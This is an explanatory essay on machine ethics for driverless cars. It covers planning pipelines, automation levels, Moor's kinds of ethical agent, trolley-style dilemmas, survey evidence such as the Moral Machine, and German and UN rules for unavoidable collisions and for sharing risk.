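# Ethical Requirements for Driverless Cars and What They Show About Machine Ethics

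## What a driverless car decides, and what machine ethics asks of it

A driverless car drives itself with no person at the controls, at least on the roads and in the weather its maker designed it for. Companies in the United States and China already sell rides in such cars. Every ride involves choices that human drivers used to make and answer for, and many of them affect people outside the car. Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave towards people and how to build them to behave that way. Its best-known driving examples involve cars about to crash, but nearly all of a driverless car's choices come up in ordinary driving.

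Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow street. (The numbers are illustrative.) The lane is 3.25 metres wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is 1.05 metres from the kerb, and the car is 2.1 metres wide including its mirrors. If the car stays in its lane, it passes with 10 centimetres to spare, which nobody would accept. Leaving a gap of 1.5 metres puts it 1.4 metres over the centre line. The cyclist is doing 15 km/h and the car 30. To pull out, pass and pull back in, the car has to gain perhaps 25 metres on the bicycle, which takes six seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 50 metres, so the road has to be clear for at least 100 metres ahead.

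At least four choices in this manoeuvre affect someone else: how much gap to leave, how fast to go, whether to wait behind the bicycle, and whether to cross the line. These choices involve trade-offs. A wider gap makes the cyclist safer but puts the passenger and anyone coming the other way at more risk. Passing at 25 km/h would make a collision less severe, but the pass would take nine seconds instead of six. Waiting delays the passenger and the drivers behind, and a car close behind a bicycle is unpleasant for the cyclist. Human drivers make these choices in a second or two, mostly without noticing. Researchers have proposed formulas for making them.

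### From sensors to steering

The classic design splits the work into four stages, each of which feeds the next.

Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the street. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw data many times a second. The software finds the objects in this data and gives each one a type, a position, a speed and a margin of error. It also places the car on a map. For the cyclist, the output might be "bicycle with rider, 25 metres ahead, 15 km/h, 75 centimetres from the kerb".

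Prediction estimates where each of those objects will be over the next several seconds, usually as a set of possible futures with probabilities. The cyclist will most likely ride straight on, but if a van is parked ahead, a swerve towards the middle of the road becomes fairly probable.

The planner makes the four choices. It generates many candidate trajectories, each specifying a path and the speeds along it. For example, the car could pass now with a wide gap, pass now with a narrower one, or slow down and follow. The planner discards any trajectory that breaks a constraint, such as a minimum distance from any person. It scores the rest with a cost function, a formula that adds up things like risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest score. It repeats this a fraction of a second later with new data, so a car that was about to pass may wait instead if another car comes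 round the bend.

Control turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects for wind, slope and worn tyres.

Perception matters ethically as well as planning, because even a planner with excellent priorities can do little without accurate information about what is on the road and where it is heading. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, with a person behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. US federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it dropped the earlier track, so it never correctly predicted Herzberg's path.

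Engineers once wrote most of these stages by hand, as rules and equations. Learned models took over perception first. By the mid-2010s neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of labelled examples, were clearly better at finding people in images than hand-written programs. Prediction followed, while control has changed least. Planning has changed more recently and less evenly. Wayve, a British company, trains a network to go from sensor data to a driving path without separate hand-written stages, and Tesla announced in 2024 that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Other developers keep the stages separate, use learned models in most of them and apply hand-written checks to the result.

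Much of the training now happens in simulators that are also learned models. ChinaTechNews' *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) describes Apollo World, which the Chinese company Baidu launched in November. It generates artificial camera and lidar data. Baidu says it can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. One test car with a safety driver would need about three years to drive that far on real roads.

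The move to learned planning matters for ethics because it changes where norms are stored. An engineer can look up the minimum gap for cyclists in the code of a hand-written planner, but a learned planner gets the gap from its training examples. If the drivers in the recordings pass at 80 centimetres, the network will tend to do the same, even though no line of code contains that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes more generally that machine learning systems are typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern the system has found.

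### Automation levels and the domain of agency

A car that can steer around a cyclist may still need a human driver. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the scale that most of the industry and many regulators use to classify systems by how they divide driving with a person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
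| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to step in |
| 3 | Drives, within set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives, within set conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

Robotaxis without a person at the wheel are Level 4. Nobody sells a Level 5 car. A less capable system can have a higher level if no person is expected to catch its mistakes. A shuttle that drives slowly around one car park with nobody in charge of it is Level 4, while a far more capable motorway system is Level 2 if its owner has to keep watching.

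SAE calls the "set conditions" the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a car's maker designed it to drive itself. A car might handle city streets at up to 70 km/h in rain but not in snow. The maker can change these limits. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

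The operational design domain covers where and when a car drives. A useful term for what the car decides while driving is the domain of agency, meaning the set of choices that are open to a machine and that its own processing settles. This definition excludes choices the car has no way of acting on and choices a person has already made for it.

The car behind the cyclist decides how much of a gap to leave, how fast to go, when to yield, and whether to cross the line or wait. It does not decide whether driverless cars should be on that street at all, how large the fleet is, or where the company offers rides. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That decision, in which no car had any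 part, changed the risks for a great many cyclists.

Engineers settle a driverless car's general priorities when they write the cost function or choose the training data, and they can answer for those priorities. One could object that the car therefore only carries out their decisions, and that its domain of agency is empty. But no engineer chose a gap of 1.4 metres for this cyclist, on this street, with a van parked ahead. Similarly, chess programmers cannot foresee the moves of a program they wrote. It is fair to say that the car chose the gap, but it does not follow that anyone is relieved of responsibility.

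The boundary also moves during a ride. When a Waymo car gets stuck or encounters something confusing, remote staff can help it. Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. To the extent that a remote worker's answer determines what the car does next, that choice is temporarily outside the car's domain of agency and is partly the worker's.

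### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the ethics of AI into questions about AI systems as objects, the tools that people make and use, and questions about them as subjects, for which there might be an ethics of their own. Machine ethics deals with the second kind. Writers in the field most often start from a classification by James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who sets it out for a general reader in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

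An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Every driverless car is an ethical-impact agent. In Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the board chair of a Tampa charity for people with sight loss describes clients getting their independence back. But by Hubbard's figures, Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California in the third quarter, and empty cars add to traffic. A car can have both effects even if no part of its software deals with independence or congestion.

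An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's examples include cockpit warnings and cash machines that check the balance before paying out. In driving, obvious examples are automatic emergency braking and a planner that keeps a fixed minimum clearance around cyclists. The planner prevents a particular wrong even though nothing in it represents right or wrong.

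An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethically relevant information, and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A planner of this kind might represent the risks to the cyclist, the passenger and the oncoming driver as separate quantities, and apply a principle for sharing risk among them, even on a street its engineers never saw.

A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. The human driver who hangs back because the cyclist looks nervous is a full ethical agent, but no car is. Moor thought machine ethics could proceed without settling whether a machine ever will be one.

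Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents because he thought stopping at implicit ones meant settling for too little. Whether cars need explicit ethics remains in dispute. The line between the two is also less sharp than the labels suggest. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same article, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", a remark that is missing from the 2009 version. Driving software supports that remark. If a cost function contains a term that grows as the car gets closer to a cyclist, the term is only a number in a sum, like the term for fuel. But it makes the planner trade the cyclist's safety against other things, case by case, which is roughly what an explicit agent is supposed to do.

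Wandmacher (2016) raises a more basic objection in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, arguing that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all. This probably changes little in the design of a planner, since the software has to output some gap whatever we call it. It matters more for blame, though Moor did not want to blame machines either. If a robot lacked full agency, Moor proposed holding it causally responsible and then repairing or reprogramming it. On either view, people remain morally responsible.

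Moor thought computers' lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to machine ethics, because they do badly in open, unpredictable settings. The reply was that a machine might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. A driverless car's operational design domain is an attempt to define such a set, though a city street with cyclists is still fairly open.

### Requirements on the car, the maker and the authority

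The phrase "ethical requirement for driverless cars" can mean three different things, and arguments about it often go wrong because people switch from one meaning to another.

A requirement on the car's behaviour concerns choices inside its domain of agency. For example, the car must leave a cyclist enough room, and wait if there isn't enough. You can check such a requirement, at least in principle, by watching what the car does.

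A requirement on the maker concerns what people at the company do before and after the ride, such as whether they test that the sensors can detect a cyclist in dark clothing at dusk, and whether they take the cars off the road if they find that the sensors can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that ethics in this field has to cover both "responsible design" and "responsible use". Both apply to a robotaxi company, which designs the driving software and runs the service.

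Ethical requirements apply to the licensing authority when it decides whether to allow the service, on what evidence and under what conditions. That decision depends on more than how well the car drives. Moor distinguishes how well a machine decides from whether it is appropriate to let it decide. His example is a robot that is able to choose someone's next meal when that person would rather choose for herself. Similarly, a city could accept that a company's cars pass cyclists well and still refuse to allow them, for example because it wants fewer cars.

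A car can meet the requirements for its behavior even when its maker has not met its own, and the reverse can also happen. A car may give a cyclist plenty of room although its maker had no good reason to expect that it would, and a car whose maker tested it with great care may still hit someone. "The car did wrong" and "the company did wrong" are therefore separate claims that need separate evidence.

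### Where driverless cars carry the public in late 2026

Waymo has the largest service in the United States. According to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, it operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 and had given 15 million rides in 2025. In February it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. California alone had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to regulator's data reported by Hubbard. In mid-August, the state's regulator had approved a much larger service area covering 18 counties, which Waymo said it would fill gradually. Las Vegas opened to riders in September, and on October 14 Waymo dropped its remaining limits on who could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, notes that Tesla and Amazon's Zoox are expanding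 too.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a Chinese-language report on Baidu's third-quarter results, writes that it had a presence in 30 cities in October and had driven a total of more than 390 million autonomous kilometres. The 30 cities include some, such as London, where the company only runs tests, so fewer offer driverless rides to the public. Apollo Go carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the quarter. For comparison, Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's total at more than 300 million miles, or about 480 million kilometres, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体, in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

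Europe has moved more slowly. Uber and Wayve opened London's first self-driving taxi service on September 3, 2026, but a person behind the wheel can take over, so these cars are not yet driverless by the definition above. The companies need separate government approval to remove that person, and Uber's head of autonomous mobility could not say how long it would take, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Waymo had planned to start commercial service in London that month, but *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported on September 15 that no permit had been issued.

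## Choosing whom to endanger when a collision cannot be avoided

Occasionally, every manoeuvre still open to a car will probably hurt someone. This section calls a collision in that situation unavoidable. A collision may be unavoidable in this sense even if the car could have stopped had it been driving 10 km/h slower, and the maker may still be to blame for the speed. A choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting an empty parked van does not meet the definition, at least at low speed, because the car can hit the van without hurting anyone.

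### Foot's driver and Thomson's bystander

Most of the debate goes back to two philosophers. In a 1967 article on abortion, Philippa Foot of Oxford imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on the first track and one is on the second, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track the driver takes. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent person executed. The judge would also be trading one life for several, but most people think the execution would be wrong.

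One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect but not as a means to an end. Foot preferred the explanation that our negative duties not to harm people are stricter than our positive duties to help them. A judge who orders the execution kills someone, while a judge who refuses only fails to help the riot's victims. The tram driver kills someone on either track, so two negative duties conflict and the driver may choose the lesser harm.

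In 1985 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but does not kill them, so on Foot's account the bystander should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought it permissible to turn the trolley, and most of the colleagues she asked agreed. Yet hardly anyone thinks it permissible to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. Thomson's "trolley problem" was the difficulty of explaining both verdicts. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that Foot and Thomson took the verdicts as given and argued about the explanation, and did not design the cases to find out what anyone should do.

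Thomson later gave up one of the verdicts. Her 2008 article "Turning the Trolley" adds a third option, letting the bystander send the trolley down a track where he himself is standing. Morality does not require him to die for the five. But Thomson argued that if he would not sacrifice himself, he cannot decently sacrifice the lone workman, so he may not turn the trolley toward the workman. A driver may still do so, because a driver who does nothing kills five people.

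It therefore matters whether a driverless car is more like the driver or the bystander. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, a short book on how to regulate such cases, compare a car that swerves to save a larger group with the bystander. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review article on the book, replies that philosophers have never convincingly explained the verdict that the bystander may redirect the trolley, and suggests we could drop it, as Thomson did. (Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg.) But a car heading towards five people is in the driver's position, since it will hit them if it carries on. Thomson changed her mind only about the bystander, so her change of mind is a weak reason against swerving, and Hölzer gives better ones.

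Paulo and Kirchmair invent a counterpart to the footbridge case, the microcar case. The brakes of an empty self-driving car fail as it approaches a red light, and it is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to save them is to steer a small driverless car carrying one passenger into the runaway car's path. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that this would be wrong, although redirecting the runaway car itself would be permissible. They admit the case is "somewhat far-fetched". It also falls outside the domain of agency of an ordinary driverless car, which controls only its own path. The case would matter in practice only if a central system controlled many cars.

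### Does a car need a rule for such cases?

The trolley cases do not show that anyone has to write a rule for cars. For that we need a further argument, which writers on the subject often leave partly unstated. It goes roughly like this:

1. Driverless cars will get into unavoidable collisions.
2. In some of these the car will have a real choice, with at least two manoeuvres that it can carry out and that endanger different people.
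3. A choice that someone makes in advance needs a justification, even if we would excuse a driver who made it in a split second.
4. Leaving the case out of the software, or out of the law, is also a choice.
5. So someone has to set a rule and defend it.

The usual objection to premise 1 is that these collisions hardly ever happen. Nobody knows how often they do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, note that drivers who die in a crash cannot tell us whether they faced a dilemma, and that survivors may not have noticed one. But even a very low rate produces cases with enough cars. At an invented rate of one per billion miles, Waymo's cars, which have driven a little over 300 million miles, would probably not have met one yet. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so if driverless cars took over all of that driving, they would meet about 3,000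 a year. That is too many to ignore, though it is small next to the tens of thousands of people who die on American roads every year. Rarity is a good reason to spend most engineering effort elsewhere, but it doesn't make the premise false. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, add that the few cases will probably get far more publicity than their number warrants.

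Premise 2 is harder to defend. Foot's driver knows how many people are on each track and that those he hits will die. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) conceded that no system yet had enough information to forecast a crash's consequences reliably. Hölzer argues that this is still largely true. Current systems cannot reliably tell a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always tell how many people are there. If the car swerves, drivers in the next lane may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed someone. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Many textbook cases also begin with a brake failure, and it is odd to assume that a car with failed brakes will steer exactly as planned.

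The car's physical limits narrow the choice further. As a rough guide, a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 metres per second squared or move sideways at about 5, but it can't do both fully at once because tyre grip is limited. At 50 km/h it stops in about 12 metres and needs about the same distance to shift two metres to the side, so swerving seldom saves anyone whom braking would not. At 100 km/h it needs about 48 metres to stop but only 25 to shift sideways, so it could swerve around a person between those distances but could not stop in time. Choices about whom to endanger therefore arise mostly at higher speeds, where losing control is also most dangerous.

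But uncertainty does not remove the choice. A planner might estimate a 30% chance of hitting a pedestrian if the car brakes and a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist if it swerves. The two options still put different people in danger. Kirchmair argues that the hard question is what probability of a collision is acceptable when the car starts a manoeuvre, given the harm to be expected. Paulo and Kirchmair's book is less helpful, because it defends trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind" in which one sets probabilities aside to isolate the moral issue. Hölzer objects that a book with advice for regulators cannot set aside what regulators most need to know, and notes that its last chapter does call for rules that take probabilities into account. Hölzer is right, because a verdict on one certain death against five does not help anyone compare a 10% chance of a death with a 60% chance of a broken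 leg. Premise 2 still holds if we read it as a claim about choosing between risks.

Lawyers considered something like premise 3 long before driverless cars. Kirchmair recounts a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915, in which a car can no longer stop but can still turn, and there are people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler answered that the driver should "certainly not" be punished for killing one of them when another would have died otherwise. In 1951 Hans Welzel similarly argued that a railway official was not culpable for diverting a runaway wagon from a passenger train into three workers. But Kohler and Welzel were asking whether to punish one person afterwards. A legislator or an engineer decides beforehand for every car that will run the software, and has plenty of time to do so, so neither can use panic as an excuse.

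The Ethics Commission accepted this asymmetry but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It held that a human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and that nobody can turn that sort of retrospective judgement into a general program. In the Commission's example, a driver on a hillside road sees children playing ahead and could choose to go over the cliff. If an automated car goes over the cliff, the programmer has already made that choice for the person inside, who dies because of someone else's decision even if it was the correct one.

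This is a serious worry for someone who would otherwise be driving. It is weaker for a robotaxi passenger, who gave up control by getting in, as a bus passenger does. It doesn't apply to the children, who had no say when a human was driving either.

Premise 4 is the easiest to defend because a planner always outputs some trajectory. If nobody has written an instruction for unavoidable collisions, the cost function or the training data will still determine the trajectory, perhaps in a way nobody has examined. Kirchmair applies the same reasoning to the law, arguing that a state that ignores a technical chance to save more people is letting some of them die, and has to justify that too.

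Hölzer proposes that driverless cars should brake by default in a crash rather than take evasive action. Braking introduces the fewest new unknowns. It also takes account of who caused the danger. Hölzer thinks most such situations would start with somebody breaking a traffic rule, and finds it questionable to weigh that person's life against the life of someone in the next lane who was keeping to the rules. A car that brakes may sometimes hit five people when it could have hit one, but Hölzer accepts this until systems can manage the uncertainties of a swerve.

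The argument works, but it supports only the modest conclusion that someone has to choose and defend a rule. "Brake hard and stay in your lane" is a perfectly good candidate. Kirchmair argues that states must set the rule by law, because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges them to protect life. Companies have their own interest in the choice. A Mercedes representative once announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of the safety of others, such as pedestrians.

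### What people say they want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when doing so would save only one pedestrian. But when participants were asked to imagine riding with a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties at a median of 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs.

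Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which everyone would like others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but wants to ride in a protective one. They argue that if driverless cars are much safer overall, a law that puts buyers off might cause more deaths than it prevents. This concern was reasonable when people expected to buy these cars, but robotaxi passengers hail a ride and probably don't ask about the cost function, although they might start to if a car sacrificed someone.

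The Moral Machine was far larger. It was a website that presented an unavoidable crash with two possible outcomes and asked the visitor what the car should do. Awad and colleagues collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session, which varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- crossing legally or illegally
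- higher or lower social status
- fit or less fit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the scenarios mixed these factors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans, more lives and the young. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, or roughly 75% against 25% in a two-way choice.

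The preferences also varied by region. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in a cluster of mostly Latin American ones. Visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher on people crossing illegally.

The sample is huge but not representative. About half a million visitors answered questions about themselves. Among them, men outnumbered women three to one and the most common age was 18, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*. The scenarios also left no uncertainty about who was there and who would die, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic.

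A more damaging criticism is that the website didn't let people answer that a car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked roughly representative American and British samples about one feature at a time. When people could only choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. On age, 77.3% chose equal treatment.

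The Moral Machine team replied in Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, that the first two options contained the word "kill" while the third referred only to treating lives equally. One could just as accurately have described the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With that wording, a smaller majority, 61.1%, supported ignoring age.

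Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state how much each factor should matter, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. Most of the preferences appeared in these data too, including the one for the young, but the preference for people of high status disappeared. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices rather than at the midpoint, which may have nudged people towards repeating those choices.

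"Treat them equally" also has to be made more specific before a car can follow it. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it can ignore gender by staying on course, by choosing at random, or by alternating from one case to the next. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, offered 102 people these specific rules instead of a general option to treat people equally. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76% of the time, against 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation. On age, only 41% of answers favoured any impartial rule, and the rest favoured saving the child. The sample is small, but support for ignoring age has now fallen from 77% to 61% to 41% as the wording changed, so it would be unwise to base a law on any one of these numbers.

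Public support for saving the larger group looks firmer, and Paulo and Kirchmair treat it as perhaps their book's most important finding. They cite Bigman and Gray for the claim that 81.6% wanted to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment, while only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer thinks they reversed the two figures, but this is probably a mistake. Bigman and Gray write that lawfulness was the only substantial difference between their two wordings. According to the Moral Machine team's reply, saving many over few was also the only question on which equal treatment was not the most popular choice.

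Such survey answers are decent evidence of what the public will tolerate, and a regulator who expects an outcry can prepare an explanation. They can also check a philosopher's claim that "we" all share some intuition. But they do not make a preference right. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, and nobody would have taken that as a reason to build that bias into cars.

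Paulo and Kirchmair want to use public opinion without being bound by it. They borrow a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, in which a policy gains support the better it fits both carefully collected public preferences and serious moral theories. If the result is unclear, they use human rights as a tie-breaker. In their example, age, the surveys conflict and so do the theories. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing people by age, while utilitarianism would favour the young, who on average have more life ahead. They break the tie in favour of ignoring age by appealing to the human right to equality, which includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions.

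Hölzer likes the proposal but doubts that it adds an independent reason, since the objection to discrimination already follows from the Kantian theory. The tie-breaker may also rule out some options without choosing among the rest. For example, a car that always saves the larger group does not discriminate by age or gender, and neither does a car that always brakes in its lane. Human rights law doesn't clearly decide between them either. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution as a ban on offsetting lives against each other, whereas the right to life in the European Convention at least does not forbid saving the greater number.

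### The German guidelines, the German act and UN Regulation 157

The Ethics Commission published 20 rules, four of which directly concern unavoidable collisions. Cars must drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise (rule 5). If danger is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property (rule 7). The Commission knew that damage to property can also hurt people, for instance when a tanker spills oil or a city loses power, but it preferred a workable rule to one that no system could yet apply. Decisions between one life and another cannot be standardised (rule 8).

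Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also forbids people who take part in creating a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, and the Ethics Commission's report gives arguments for both. One rests on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court ruled out sacrificing the innocent people aboard a hijacked aircraft to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The other is that an engineer who programs a car does not know who the victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk for every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The Commission compares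 this with compulsory vaccination. It nevertheless refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, though it allows that the answer may differ when several lives are already in immediate danger, and it admits that its members did not reach agreement.

The condition about lowering risk equally is harder to meet than it looks, because a rule that always spares the larger group moves danger towards people who are on their own. Someone who cycles alone every day may benefit less from the rule than a family that walks to school together, and could even be at greater risk because of it.

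The German parliament adopted only part of this in its 2021 act on autonomous driving. As Kirchmair reports, the act requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take account of their importance, with human life ranking highest.
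- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give weight to personal characteristics.

The act contains neither the ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to save the greater number. A 2022 decree added that the car must not put protecting its occupants above protecting other people when it can save the occupants only by endangering the others. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" and criticises parliament for otherwise leaving the dilemmas open.

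UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are Level 3, so a person must be ready to take over. In Hölzer's summary, such a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking, does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard. Hölzer argues that the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 hardly matters here, because asking a person to take over moments before a crash is pointless.

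### A child ahead and a cyclist in the next lane

Suppose a car is doing 70 km/h on a road with two lanes in the same direction when a child runs out 24 metres ahead. In the next lane, about level with the child, someone is cycling at 20 km/h. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits the child at about 30 km/h. If it swerves, it clears the child with less than two metres to spare and hits the cyclist while going about 50 km/h faster than the bicycle. These numbers are illustrative and are based on the same braking and steering limits as before, plus a quarter of a second to react.

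Regulation 157 requires the car to brake, because swerving would cause a collision with another road user. The German act also supports braking, since a slower impact would probably do less harm. The planner must not favour the child because of age, regardless of what visitors to the Moral Machine would have preferred. It is less clear whether the planner may consider that a small body is more easily injured, because this prediction about harm is based on a personal characteristic.

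If there are three children ahead and still one cyclist, the answer under Regulation 157 stays the same. The act gives no guidance on how to weigh the number of people at risk. The Commission's rule against offsetting victims supports braking. Its remark about lives already in immediate danger might support swerving, if it also covers a cyclist who was safe until the car turned. Most Moral Machine visitors would probably have swerved, while Hölzer would brake.

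In another version of the case, there is again only one child, but the cyclist is further along the road, so the planner expects the swerve to miss the bicycle 95 times out of 100. The three conditions in Regulation 157, as Hölzer gives them, contain no probability, so the maker has to decide whether a 5% chance of hitting the cyclist amounts to causing a collision. The condition that swerving be at least as safe as braking is also ambiguous, because the swerve is much safer for the child and the cyclist taken together but more dangerous for the cyclist, who would have been at no risk if the car had braked.

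## Sharing risk fairly in ordinary driving

A driverless car constantly shifts risk from one person to another, usually without anyone getting hurt. Suppose it is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. If it keeps slightly to the right, it is less likely to hit the truck and more likely to hit the small car. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a 2014 patent for a car that does this, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. No passenger would notice the difference on one trip, but over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without having been asked to accept that risk.

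Every trajectory divides risk among road users. When a car passes a cyclist, the gap it leaves affects how much risk each of them bears, and even waiting behind the bicycle slightly raises the chance that someone will hit the car from behind. Human drivers make these choices too, but each makes them differently, whereas a company that runs the same planner in thousands of cars repeats one choice in all of them.

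### Risk management instead of dilemmas

Goodall, an engineer at Virginia's transport research council, wants the ethics of driverless cars to start from risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Trolley cases leave out probabilities and intermediate options, such as swerving as far as the tunnel wall allows and hoping the child moves. Goodall would still use trolley cases as a stress test. They can reveal, for instance, that a car that always minimises harm would hit a motorcyclist who wears a helmet rather than one who doesn't, which most people would find unfair.

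A 2015 Google patent shows how a car might calculate risk. In its example, a car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it could move to the left lane to see better. The patent assigns a magnitude and a probability to each thing that might go wrong, then multiplies them to get a penalty. Being hit from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so its penalty is 3. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of only 10 but a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. The numbers are only examples, but under this method a very unlikely disaster can count as much as a minor problem that is far more likely.

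Some of the weights a car gives to safety and delay could come from public policy. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 values of $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. At those values, waiting 20 seconds behind a bicycle costs one passenger about 7 cents, so the car should wait if passing at once would add more than about a 1 in 130 million chance of killing someone. Goodall warns against using such values when a death is nearly certain, since nobody uses them to decide whether to rescue trapped miners, and suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

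Multiplying and adding does not settle who should bear the risk. Goodall turns to the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson for that question. Hansson distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, the people who benefit from it, and the people who decide. His seven questions include whether those exposed benefit, whether they had a say, whether they know about the risk, and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. A robotaxi passenger does fairly well on these questions because they chose the ride and benefit from it. The cyclist doesn't benefit from being passed, had no say in it, and doesn't know how the planner weighs the gap, while the company that made the planner earns a fare.

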